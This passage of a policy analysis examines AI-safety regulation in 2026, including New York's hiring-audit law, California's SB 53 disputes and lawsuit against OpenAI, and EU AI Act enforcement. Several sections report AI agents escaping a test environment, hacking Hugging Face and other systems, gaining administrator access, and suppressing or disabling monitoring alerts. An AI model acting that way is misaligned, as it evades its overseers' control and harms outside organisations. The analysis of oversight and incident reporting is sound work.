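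METR could not fine Anthropic, but preparing for METR's review still uncovered something Anthropic had overlooked. This fits Short and Toffel's finding that surveillance helps companies keep voluntary promises. It also fits the later view of Andrew King, who co-wrote the chemical industry study. In the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, he wrote that effective programs tend to combine third-party checks with pressure from outside groups or the threat of regulation.

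It is hard to know how much the promises achieved by themselves, because companies also expected laws in California and Europe, had business customers who asked about safety, and competed for researchers who cared about it. What the largest developers did after SB 53 took effect is weaker evidence about voluntary promises, because their safety frameworks were no longer voluntary. Outside reviewers can examine only the companies that let them in. If the most careful developers are the most willing to be reviewed, METR's reports will make the industry look better than it is.

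Companies sometimes do more than they have promised. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported on November 30 that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up. Nine months earlier, it had withdrawn its promise to pause training regardless of what competitors did. Pausing releases is different from pausing training, since a company can keep training models and using them internally without releasing them. But delaying a release costs the company revenue, so it is stronger evidence of commitment to safety than a new document.

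In the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which announced Anthropic's pause, Amodei (2026) wrote that the danger from AI depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold a model back. Anthropic was willing in November 2026, but because the pause was voluntary, the company can also choose when to end it.

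## What have New York City's and California's AI laws changed?

New York City and California can now penalize companies for neglecting duties that were once voluntary. New York's Local Law 144 covers employers that use software to screen job candidates, and California's SB 53 covers developers of frontier AI models. Both laws leave an important decision to the company. An employer in New York judges whether the law covers its software, and a developer in California writes the safety framework it must then follow.

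### What New York's hiring law requires

Local Law 144 applies to tools that use AI or statistics to score, classify or recommend candidates for a job or promotion. The city began enforcing it in July 2023. An employer that uses such a tool must do the following:

1. Have an independent auditor test the tool for bias by sex, race and ethnicity within the year before using it.
2. Publish a summary of the results.
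3. Notify candidates who live in the city at least ten business days before using the tool on them.

The audit compares how often the tool selects people from different groups. Suppose a tool advances 40% of men and 30% of women. The impact ratio for women is then 30 divided by 40, or 0.75. American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum. An employer that publishes a ratio of 0.5 has complied with Local Law 144, although a rejected candidate could sue under discrimination law. The city was relying on publicity to make employers abandon biased tools.

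An employer that used an unaudited tool every day for a year could owe New York City $546,500, because each day counts as a separate violation, with a fine of $500 for the first and up to $1,500 for each later one. If an audit cost $20,000 (an invented figure), a 3.7% chance of owing $546,500 would make the audit worth buying. So if employers ignore the law, it is more likely because they don't expect the city to catch them, or don't think the law applies to them, than because the fines are too small.

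### Why a missing audit does not prove a breach

In *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators looked for the required documents from 391 employers. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates, so fewer than 5% of the employers had published an audit.

The other 95% may not have broken the law, which covers a tool only if it "substantially" assists or replaces human judgment. Under the city's narrow definition, that happens only when the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule conclusions drawn from other evidence. If a recruiter treats a score as one of several equally weighted factors, the law doesn't require an audit.

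Outsiders can't see how much weight a recruiter gives a hiring tool's score, and an employer that considers itself exempt doesn't have to explain why. A missing audit could mean that the employer uses no such tool, that it uses one in an exempt way, or that it is breaking the law. Wright and colleagues called this "null compliance".

The definition also gives employers an easy way to avoid an audit: they can keep the tool and put a person nominally in charge of the decision. Candidates may be better off than with an audit if that person reads the applications, but very little changes if the person accepts the tool's ranking every time. Only an inspector inside the company could tell which is happening.

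Nearly all the audits that Wright and colleagues located reported ratios above 0.8. The tools may have been fair, but employers with bad results also had a reason not to publish their audits. A poor ratio could help a rejected candidate sue for discrimination, while withholding it risked a fine that the city seldom pursued. The published audits may therefore make hiring software look fairer than it is.

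In *Auditing Work* (2024), Groves, Metcalf and colleagues drew on interviews with people who worked under the law and concluded that industry lobbying had narrowed the definition until most companies thought their tools were exempt. Auditors also struggled to get the data they needed from employers and software vendors, so even a willing employer could have trouble producing a meaningful audit.

### What the state's auditors found

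The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection relied largely on complaints to find violations. This approach suits Local Law 144 badly, because a candidate who never receives a notice has no way of knowing that software rejected them, whereas under a law against overcharging, customers can see the bill. The employers that ignore Local Law 144 most completely are therefore the least likely to attract a complaint.

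*Enforcement of Local Law 144* (December 2025), an audit by the New York State Comptroller, found that the department had received only two complaints about hiring tools. Some candidates may have tried to complain and failed. When the Comptroller's staff made test calls about such tools to the city's 311 hotline, 75% of the calls never reached the department.

The department had also checked 32 companies on its own initiative and found one case of noncompliance. The State Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 instances of potential noncompliance. They could call these only "potential" because, like Wright's students, they had trouble deciding which tools the law covered. Since both reviews covered the same companies, the gap must have come from differences in how they were conducted. If all 17 instances were real breaches, the department had caught at most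 about 6% of them.

Heyes and Rickman's environmental agency could tolerate one breach in exchange for better compliance elsewhere, because it knew about the breach. New York's department had little to offer in such an exchange. Its position was closer to that of Gujarat's pollution regulator before the auditing reform, when plants submitted reports that nobody had reason to trust.

In January 2026, soon after the audit, a new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, put the department under Samuel Levine, who had directed consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. An appointment like this can make employers expect stricter enforcement even if the law doesn't change. But the department would still need a way to find violations without relying on job candidates to notice them.

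Wright et al. and the Comptroller examined paperwork and enforcement but did not measure whether hiring became fairer. The law could therefore have affected the tools, for instance if vendors fixed biased software before selling it in New York.

### What SB 53 requires

California largely avoided New York's uncertainty about whom the law covers. SB 53's heavier duties apply only to companies above thresholds of computing power and revenue, and few people would dispute that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic exceed them. The arguments have been about what the law requires of these companies.

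| Duty of a large developer | Who receives the information |
|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework and review it every year | The public |
| Publish a report with each new model, including summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments and the role of outside evaluators | The public |
| Summarize catastrophic risks from using models inside the company, normally every three months | The state's Office of Emergency Services |
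| Report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The Office of Emergency Services or, in the urgent case, a suitable authority such as the police |
| Give employees an anonymous way to report dangers | The company's own officers and directors |
| Follow the framework | Nobody, unless an investigator asks |

The last duty is the most likely to change conduct and the hardest to check from outside. A developer can remove trade secrets and security details from what it publishes, as long as it describes and justifies the cuts. Reports to the Office of Emergency Services are exempt from public records requests. The office must publish anonymized summaries of the incidents starting only in January 2027, so the public had no official count of them during the law's first year.

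Employees could fill some of the gap. SB 53 protects staff who work on severe risks if they report a serious danger or a violation, and it lets them sue over retaliation. Otherwise, only the Attorney General can enforce the law, so employees can't sue their employer for breaking its framework.

The bill was once stronger. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, its supporters dropped a requirement for independent audits and raised the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million to answer opponents' concerns. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, attributed the weakening to technology industry lobbying. The audits would not have started until 2030, so they would not have settled any of the disputes of 2026, but they would have given developers a reason to write frameworks that an auditor could test.

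### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

In February 2026, about five weeks after SB 53 took effect, the Midas Project made its first accusation, which concerned OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex. It said the model's high cybersecurity risk required extra safeguards under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's safety framework since 2023. OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if the model also had long-range autonomy, and that it had clarified the ambiguous wording in the safety report released with the model.

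Nolan reported that The Midas Project also made a second argument. Even if OpenAI was right about the wording, the group said, it couldn't prove that the model lacked such autonomy, because an earlier and less capable OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks independently. OpenAI answered that its experts, including its internal Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed the results of its proxy tests.

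The dispute depends partly on how a court would interpret a safety framework under SB 53. Courts commonly interpret an ambiguous contract against the party that drafted it, which would hurt OpenAI, but an ambiguous criminal law in favor of the accused, which would help it. A framework resembles both, since the company wrote the text but the state can punish a breach. No court has said which approach applies.

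OpenAI published its clarification on the day it released the model, in a document about that model, so it looks more like a defense than a rule. The engineers may still have understood the framework that way all along, but only OpenAI's internal records from before the release would show whether they had. The Attorney General can demand those records, but his office would not say whether it was investigating.

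Other developers learned from this that a watchdog would compare their releases with their frameworks line by line, but they did not learn which reading was correct. That scrutiny gives them a reason either to follow their frameworks more carefully or to put less in them.

### The missing risk tiers

In May 2026, OpenAI published a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, written to meet the requirements of laws such as SB 53. It said the company would assess each new model and assign it a tier from one to three for each of four risks: cyber offense, harmful manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. Each tier commits OpenAI to particular precautions.

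In September, the Midas Project said OpenAI hadn't assigned tiers in any of its major releases since then. Forlini listed those releases as a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. The safety reports for these models had no section on any of the four categories and didn't mention the tiers. The Midas Project counted at least three violations in the year.

OpenAI said it was "confident" that it complied with SB 53. It had evaluated GPT-5.6 and Astra under its older Preparedness Framework and placed Astra in that framework's highest category for cyber risk. It described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach, and its newer framework as an explanation of how its practices fit particular regulations.

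This reply works better for some risks than for others. Someone who wants to know about Astra's cyber capabilities can find a detailed assessment under a different name. But the Midas Project pointed out that the Preparedness Framework doesn't include an assessment of loss of control, so the evaluations OpenAI cited were not a substitute for one. The gap stood out because, by September, OpenAI's agents had already escaped a test and attacked another company.

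OpenAI might have assigned the tiers internally without publishing them. The case would then depend on whether its framework promised publication. Arguing that it made no such promise would be a difficult defense, because SB 53 separately requires a large developer to publish summaries of the catastrophic risk assessments it carries out under its framework. OpenAI could still argue that its existing reports met this requirement.

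The September accusation is stronger than the one in February, because anyone can see that a tier is missing without measuring autonomy or guessing what the drafters meant. OpenAI could also fix the omission by publishing three models' tiers, which would cost far less than delaying one release. The maximum penalty would be $3 million if the state treated each model as one violation, or $12 million if it counted each of the 12 missing tiers. Neither sum would matter much to OpenAI, but a ruling that it had broken a safety law might.

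The two frameworks also make it harder to tell which document binds the company. A developer that keeps one framework for its engineers and another for regulators can answer a complaint about either by pointing to the other. SB 53 would work better if it required each developer to name the one document it promises to follow.

### Why the Hugging Face attack fell below the reporting threshold

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI announced that its agents had escaped an isolated test environment and hacked Hugging Face. The agents used stolen credentials and a previously unknown flaw to reach Hugging Face's servers, according to Boone. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* from the California Attorney General's Office says that hundreds of agents took part, that the attack lasted about two and a half days, and that OpenAI, by its own account, found out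 only when Hugging Face told it days later.

California said the attack did not meet SB 53's threshold for reporting, as Pho noted. The law's definition of a critical safety incident suggests why. There are four kinds:

1. Someone gains unauthorized access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
2. A catastrophic risk becomes real and causes harm. The law counts a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in damage.
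3. A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behavior, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

The attack was plainly a loss of control, but nobody reported a death or injury, and no public estimate put the damage near $1 billion. That rules out the first three. The fourth is a closer call. The agents broke out of a test, so lawyers could argue about whether they deceived OpenAI or merely evaded it, and about how much the episode showed about the risk of catastrophe.

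A later discovery fits the fourth kind better. In early October, OpenAI reported that agents it was using internally had suppressed monitoring alerts and disabled monitoring. If they did this by deception, the incident would qualify only if it also showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The developer makes that judgment first, and because incident reports are confidential, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI filed one.

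The threshold was a political choice. In 2024, the state senator Scott Wiener wrote a tougher bill, SB 1047. It would have required developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours, including cases where a model acted autonomously in ways that no user had asked for and that demonstrably raised the risk of severe harm. Eight of California's members of Congress opposed the bill, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Wiener then wrote SB 53, which Newsom signed. After the attack, Wiener told Pho that Newsom should have signed SB 1047.

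SB 1047 would have been more likely to cover the attack, though OpenAI could have disputed the degree of risk under that wording too. The public found out anyway because OpenAI announced the attack. The higher threshold matters more for incidents that have no outside victim to alert the public.

### From investigation to lawsuit

Falling below the reporting threshold didn't protect OpenAI from investigation. Attorney General Rob Bonta announced a formal inquiry in September, and at the end of the month he served a subpoena. He sued on November 16, less than seven weeks later. (The EU opened its own inquiry into the incident.)

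Bonta says OpenAI obstructed him. According to the complaint, the company answered his subpoenas with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reported the same allegations. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the Attorney General's office. It also says it has strengthened its safeguards since the attack, published technical and independent reports, and created a framework for detecting agents that act against its instructions or goals.

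Both accounts could be partly true. A company can publish a lot about one attack and still withhold a list of the others, and its lawyers would have good reason to do so under threat of a lawsuit. In Ayres and Braithwaite's theory, regulators should escalate when a firm refuses to cooperate. But escalation can make the firm share less, because anything it hands over may appear in a complaint. The state's figure of more than 80 loss-of-control incidents came from OpenAI, and Bonta made it central to his public case.

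Besides the attack on Hugging Face, the complaint alleges that OpenAI's agents attacked databases of widely used code, informational websites, and foreign government databases containing health information. In another incident, swarms of experimental agents allegedly gained administrator-level access to OpenAI's own critical systems. The state says that OpenAI trains and experiments with new models without some of the protections in its public ones, and that it missed or ignored signs of the escape in the weeks before the attack. OpenAI has not yet had to answer these claims in court.

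### Does the lawsuit use SB 53?

The complaint's title page cites two laws: the Unfair Competition Law and a section of the Civil Code on public nuisances, which are conditions that harm a whole community. Neither the title page nor the introduction mentions SB 53. The introduction alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies", which sounds like a breach of the duty to follow a framework, but the state uses this allegation to argue that OpenAI's public assurances were misleading.

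A breach of SB 53 could count as unfair competition, because courts let California use its Unfair Competition Law to pursue violations of other statutes. But the penalty would then come from the older law, and SB 53's own penalty would remain unused.

The older laws have practical advantages for Bonta. SB 53 provides for fines, but he wants a court to make OpenAI change how it tests its models and give up profits from practices he considers unsafe. A public nuisance claim is meant to end a danger. California cities and counties used one against former makers of lead paint, who agreed in 2019 to pay $305 million toward removing the paint from homes.

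The older laws may also allow larger penalties. The Unfair Competition Law's maximum is $2,500 per violation, so 400 violations would equal one maximum penalty of $1 million under SB 53. But courts can find many violations when a company misleads many people. In 2022, a California appeals court upheld a penalty of about $302 million against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of surgical mesh, at $1,250 per violation. If a court counted each person who relied on OpenAI's assurances as a violation, the total could far exceed $1 million.

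These claims also have weaknesses. The attack on Hugging Face ended in July, unlike the continuing hazard of lead paint on a wall, so the state has to show that OpenAI's continuing tests endanger the public. It must also show that the company's assurances were specific enough to mislead someone. *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (Lecher, 2026) quotes Bonta's claim that the incident was "entirely foreseeable". If he is right, OpenAI should have prevented it, but a court would still have to decide how much precaution the law required for a kind of test that hardly existed a few years earlier.

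The suit gives other developers good reason to believe that California will sue over a serious incident, but it leaves them less certain what the state would sue them for. A company can comply fully with SB 53 and still face a claim under a law that mentions neither AI nor frameworks. Calfee and Craswell's work suggests that this uncertainty could make some developers more careful than the law requires. But it gives them no reason to take particular care over SB 53's documents, except where a false statement could support a deception claim.

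### Did California single out OpenAI?

OpenAI's complaint that California had singled it out deserves more attention than a defendant's complaint usually does, because Anthropic had disclosed four comparable cases in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during security tests. Weak supervision also seems to be common. Johnson noted that groups such as METR had told Congress that many frontier companies rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor the models they test, or on written instructions to restrain them.

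California could justify treating the two companies differently. It says OpenAI lost control of its agents more than 80 times, and that one attack involved hundreds of agents. It also accuses OpenAI of withholding information, whereas Anthropic searched hundreds of millions of transcripts and published what it found. Rewarding the company that disclosed more would be a sensible use of discretion, because it gives every developer a reason to look for its own incidents. But Bonta hasn't publicly explained his choice in those terms, so developers have to infer his reasons.

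Bonta also hasn't cleared Anthropic. Cheng (2026) reported in *Rob Bonta* at the end of September that Bonta's team was "looking very closely" at both companies. If a case against Anthropic follows, OpenAI will just have been first. The objection will look much stronger if no case follows and the evidence turns out to be similar.

The safety commitments OpenAI made to Bonta's office in 2025, as part of an agreement over its corporate restructuring, may also have affected his decision. Florida sued OpenAI in June and at least eight states did so in October, but those cases concern what ChatGPT tells its users. Barmann (2026), in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*, compared Florida's suit to Bonta's because Florida's accuses OpenAI of releasing ChatGPT without knowing whether it was safe.

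### Why OpenAI asked for a stronger law

In August 2026, a month after the attack became public, OpenAI called for California to strengthen SB 53, saying the law should "be amended to expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). This reversed the company's earlier opposition to the law (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

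OpenAI may have concluded from the attack that the law was too weak. It may also have had commercial reasons. A stronger law would make its rivals pay for the same improvements, and a detailed statute would be easier to plan for than a nuisance claim, whose limits only a judge can settle.

The request had little downside for OpenAI at the time. California's legislative session was due to end on August 31, nine days after Chen's report, which left hardly any time for a substantial amendment. OpenAI could have adopted stronger safeguards in its own framework at any time, and SB 53 would then have made them binding on OpenAI but not on its competitors.

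### What has changed at the developers

By early December 2026, California had not announced any penalty under SB 53. The clearest change the law has helped produce is in company documents. OpenAI's May framework includes a category for loss of control, which its older framework lacked, so outsiders can now hold the company to a written commitment.

Even that change may be due more to Europe than to California. OpenAI's document uses the same four risk categories as the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, which also asks companies to define risk tiers. SB 53 lets developers choose their own categories, but it added a California official who could sue if OpenAI ignored the ones in its document.

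SB 53 has also given critics a legal basis for complaints. In 2025, when Google published a safety report late, critics could only say that it had broken a promise. After the Midas Project found missing tiers in 2026, it could cite a statute and a penalty, and OpenAI had to state publicly that it was obeying the law. That statement would itself be a violation if it were materially false and OpenAI had no reasonable, good-faith basis for it.

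There is much less evidence that the law has changed how developers test or release models. OpenAI strengthened its safeguards after July, but any competent company would have responded to the embarrassing security failure it had just suffered. Anthropic paused releases in November without citing a legal obligation. The law could have caused changes that nobody outside the companies has seen, such as an engineer winning an argument because the framework was now binding. The first official summaries of incidents and whistleblower reports, due from January 2027, may provide some evidence.

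### The threat of federal pre-emption

Congress could override, or pre-empt, state AI laws by passing a national one. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws from a budget bill. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge these laws in court. An executive order can't repeal a state statute, so SB 53 stays in force unless a court blocks it or Congress overrides it.

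Congress had not displaced state AI laws by the time California sued OpenAI. Barmann, citing CNBC, reported that a comprehensive AI bill was still pending, even though OpenAI and Anthropic both supported it. The bill's effect on California would depend on how much state law it displaced. During the 2025 debate, lawmakers considered exempting general laws that treat AI like any other product. A bill with a similar exemption would end SB 53 but could leave the Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance claims available.

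The prospect of Congress overriding SB 53 could weaken the law even if Congress never acts. In Scholz's model, a firm that expects the rules to change has less to gain from building a good record with its present regulator. A developer that expects SB 53 to disappear within a year therefore has little reason to set up expensive testing for it. The developer would still have to worry about the older laws, which an Attorney General can use even if its paperwork is in order.

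## What did the European Union's year of AI duties without fines produce?

Since August 2, 2025, the European Union's AI Act has placed duties on companies that provide general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. But the European Commission could not investigate or fine these companies until August 2, 2026, a date they knew in advance.

### What the Act requires

All providers must document their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the content they used for training, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). If a model poses "systemic risk", its provider must also notify the Commission, test the model, reduce risks such as loss of control, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. The Act presumes such a risk if training took more than 10^25 computational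 operations, a tenth of the threshold in California's SB 53.

The Act takes effect in stages, which WSGR Data Advisor, a law firm's newsletter, sets out.

| Date | What begins |
|---|---|
| August 2, 2025 | Duties on new general-purpose models |
| August 2, 2026 | The Commission's powers to investigate and fine their providers |
| August 2, 2027 | Duties on general-purpose models released before August 2025 |
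| December 2, 2027 (originally August 2, 2026) | Duties on high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job candidates |
| August 2, 2028 (originally August 2, 2027) | Duties on high-risk AI inside regulated products, such as machinery |

According to Christoph, the Commission can start by demanding documents. If those are not enough, or if its scientific advisers raise an alert, it can evaluate the model itself. It can then require the provider to reduce a risk or, in extreme cases, withdraw the model. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so any company with a turnover below €500 million faces a maximum of €15 million, which is 30% of turnover for a company with a turnover of €50 million.

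These steps resemble Ayres and Braithwaite's enforcement pyramid, but during the first year the Commission could use only the bottom level, persuasion.

### Who signed the Code of Practice

Companies can show that they comply by following a voluntary Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. To follow the safety chapter, companies must write a safety framework, have outsiders evaluate their models (with some exceptions), and report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning of it.

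Soares (2026) reports in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed the Code. xAI signed only the safety chapter and objected especially to the copyright chapter. Meta refused to sign, saying the Code created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act.

Signing demanded little at first, because the Commission had promised not to reproach signatories during the first year for failing to carry out every commitment at once. Companies also risked little by refusing, since nobody could be fined, although Meta and xAI still had to obey the Act itself. The list of signatories is therefore better evidence of which companies wanted a good relationship with the Commission than of how they built or tested their models.

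### What companies disclosed

The training-data summary is the easiest duty for outsiders to check. The Commission's template requires developers to list their main data sources, including the most heavily used websites. Yet Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that many developers had provided only cursory information or none by August 2026.

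The legal risk of publishing this document may explain this, since even a weak threat should otherwise get a company to do easy paperwork that everyone can see. Authors and publishers could use a candid list of sources as evidence in a copyright lawsuit, and such lawsuits can be expensive. In September 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle claims that it had used pirated books. Employers in New York had a similar reason to withhold an unflattering bias audit. A fine would have to outweigh the legal risk of disclosure as well as the cost of filling in the form.

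Safety documents are harder to judge. Signatories send their frameworks and a report on each high-risk model to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees these models, but the Code asks them to publish summaries only where this helps to assess or reduce a risk. The public may therefore be unable to tell whether a company complied fully or sent in something inadequate. The European Commission wrote in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* (2026), an official answer on its powers, that most of the relevant providers had signed the Code and were implementing it, though it was describing the results of its own policy.

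Some evidence suggests that the Act changed what companies wrote and reported. OpenAI's framework of May 2026 used the Code's four risk categories, and Euractiv has reported that the company notified the EU of the Hugging Face attack under the Act. California's SB 53 did not require a report of that attack because the Code's definition of a serious incident is broader than California's.

### Why the dates can't isolate the effect of fines

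If companies publish better summaries in 2027 than they did in early 2026, the threat of fines might be the reason, but other changes could make the fines look more effective than they were. SB 53 took effect in January 2026, AI agents from two leading companies broke into other organizations' systems, and compliance staff had another year to learn the rules.

Other problems push the estimate in the opposite direction. Companies knew in advance when fines would become possible, so some of the effect may have appeared before then. They had reason to prepare early, because a summary that was missing in 2025 could lead to a fine if it was still missing in August 2026. A one-time breach in 2025, such as releasing a model without testing it, would probably be harder to punish. The Commission may also uncover old breaches with its new powers, which would make conduct look worse just as it was improving.

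To estimate the effect of the fines, a researcher would need a comparison group that faced the same conditions without them. Older models come fairly close, because providers have until August 2027 to meet the duties for them. Suppose companies publish full summaries for 50% of new models and 20% of old ones before August 2026, and the figures rise to 80% and 30% over the next year. The 10-point rise for old models would represent general changes such as public pressure, and the extra 20 points for new models would be the estimated effect of the fines. The test would be imperfect because companies retire old models, and a legal team that fills in the form for a new model may do the old ones at the same time.

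The Commission may already have the data for a simpler comparison. It asked some developers informally about copyright, and in August it sent formal requests to those that had not replied. If most of them answered the formal requests, the Commission's legal power was probably the reason, since the question was much the same.

### From conversation to formal requests

The AI Office spent the first year holding "technical compliance dialogues" with providers about how to assess and reduce the risks of their models. Shortly before its new powers began, it called the dialogues its "first tool of choice" and said they would continue, with formal powers available where talking wasn't enough.

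This could reduce legal uncertainty, because a company can ask what a duty means before it acts. But the dialogues are private, so an answer clarifies the law only for the company that receives it, and not for every developer as a court ruling would. Companies also learned from the announcement that a fine was unlikely to be the first response to a breach, which lowers the expected penalty for a company willing to negotiate.

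The Office still used its powers quickly. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first formal requests to August 24, three weeks after the powers began. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, confirmed the timing to Euractiv that week. Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers, described the Office's earlier approach as "very cooperative". The Office asked companies how they protect their models from theft by people or AI, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor models after release. The Commission also asked more than 30 companies about copyright.

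The Commission used this power gently. A company that ignores a request risks a fine only if the Commission sends a second request and the company ignores that too. Virkkunen also said that the safety requests did not go to every provider, because the Commission had already been in close contact with some of them. Companies that had been open were spared a formal demand, the kind of reward that sustains cooperation in Scholz's model. But Virkkunen didn't name the recipients, so other developers couldn't tell what conduct attracted a request.

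Some reports give October as the start of enforcement because a separate inquiry became public that month. On October 9, dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported that the Commission had demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic about cyberattacks by their AI systems. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reported that both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged them insufficient. In November, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarized the Commission's questions, which covered how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed since. The Commission also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor.

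By early December, the Commission had not announced a fine or opened a formal case. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, cited a Bloomberg report that formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic could begin in December or January. A Commission spokesperson said only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies.

The Commission thought it needed more information than the companies had volunteered, which suggests that the power to compel answers matters. The inquiry also shows that signing the Code didn't protect a company from scrutiny after a serious incident. Unlike California, which had sued only OpenAI, the Commission was questioning both companies.

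A penalty could still be years away. The Commission's first fine under the Digital Services Act, against X, followed a two-year investigation. A case against an AI developer that opened in January 2027 and took as long would end in January 2029. Christoph argues that platforms adjusted their conduct once the Commission asked questions and published preliminary findings, well before any fine. Investors reacted similarly to Europe's stronger securities regulators. But a developer in a close race might not adjust its conduct that early, because it cares much more about this year's lead than about a fine two years later.

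### Does the Act cover a model that is still being tested?

OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents escaped during tests, and Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether the Act covers a model that escapes its testing environment. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model's release, and lawyers Constantin cited said this exemption covered such testing.

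Virkkunen disagrees, and said on October 9 that the existing rules were adequate for dealing with rogue agents, according to The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026). People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

The Act's text gives the Commission a good argument. It requires providers to address systemic risks that may stem from "the development, the placing on the market, or the use" of their models, so it plainly covers development. In the month before the powers began, Virkkunen stressed in *Remarks by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen on the Action plan on Cybersecurity* that advanced models must also be evaluated before they reach the European market. It would be odd for the law to require these tests but not cover the dangers they might create.

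The companies also have a good argument. The exemption explicitly mentions testing, and a court may decide that the duty to consider development risks begins only when a company releases the model. A developer would then have to account for those risks when it launched a product, but would have no duties under the Act for an experimental model it never sold.

The exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, as *EU AI Act Research Exemptions Under Scrutiny* explains. The agents reached the real world, since they attacked working systems. But real-world testing normally means that a company deliberately tries a product outside the laboratory, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic intended that.

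Whether an exemption for work done before release applies could depend on the model. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that one of the two models in the Hugging Face attack was OpenAI's flagship, Sol. If OpenAI had already released Sol in Europe when the test took place, it would struggle to claim the exemption for that model. It would have a stronger case for an unreleased model in the same test.

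A formal case might not settle the dispute. The Act lets a company offer commitments, and the Commission can make them binding and close the case. OpenAI or Anthropic could promise to contain its tests better without conceding that the law required it. That might improve safety sooner than years of litigation would, but other developers still wouldn't know whether the Act applied to their own experiments.

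### A small office with few companies to watch

Stan reported that the Commission's evaluation unit had 36 people when its powers began. Other counts differ slightly by date and team. Soares was told that the AI Office had 145 staff, of whom 38 worked on AI safety and 34 on regulation and compliance. The Commission has proposed 38 more posts for enforcement, but they depend on the EU's 2027 budget.

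The AI Office has several safety staff for each leading developer, which is generous compared with most regulators, but one developer can create a lot of work. Anthropic's search for further incidents, for example, covered about 481 million transcripts. If 36 people each read one transcript a minute, they would need more than a century of working days to read them all. In practice they would use software and rely on the developer for the transcripts.

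A panel of 60 independent experts advises the Office, and people who work with AI providers can report violations through a confidential channel. Such reports could be especially valuable as a source of information about internal testing, which outsiders rarely see. But the Commission doesn't expect its planned expansion of testing capacity to be ready until 2027, so it gained the right to evaluate models before it had all the means to do so. The regulation that sets the procedure for evaluations and fines took effect on August 10, eight days after the powers did, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

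Campaigners largely agree on what a small office should do. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a group that studies AI risk, told Soares that the Office should concentrate on the few providers with the most capable models and act early, because the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years. An open letter that Uuk described asked the EU to verify what companies declare about their computing power and test results. The auditing reform in Gujarat addressed the same problem of unreliable reports. Without checks, formal requests could produce longer answers that are no more reliable than the voluntary ones.

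### What the postponement taught companies that had prepared

The Commission kept to its timetable for general-purpose models but not for high-risk systems, which include software that helps decide who gets a job or a loan. The main duties on these systems were due to start on August 2, 2026. In July 2025, after dozens of European companies asked for a two-year pause, a Commission spokesperson said there would be no pause or grace period. But in November the Commission proposed a delay, and the final law moved the date to December 2, 2027.

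Companies also learned late that the deadline would move. Lawmakers were still negotiating in May 2026, less than three months before the duties were due to begin, so a careful company had to prepare for a date that might change. Suppose the required checks cost a bank €1 million a year. If the bank began them on the original date and kept them running, it will spend about €1.3 million before the law requires them. A competitor that ignored the original deadline saved that money and faced no penalty.

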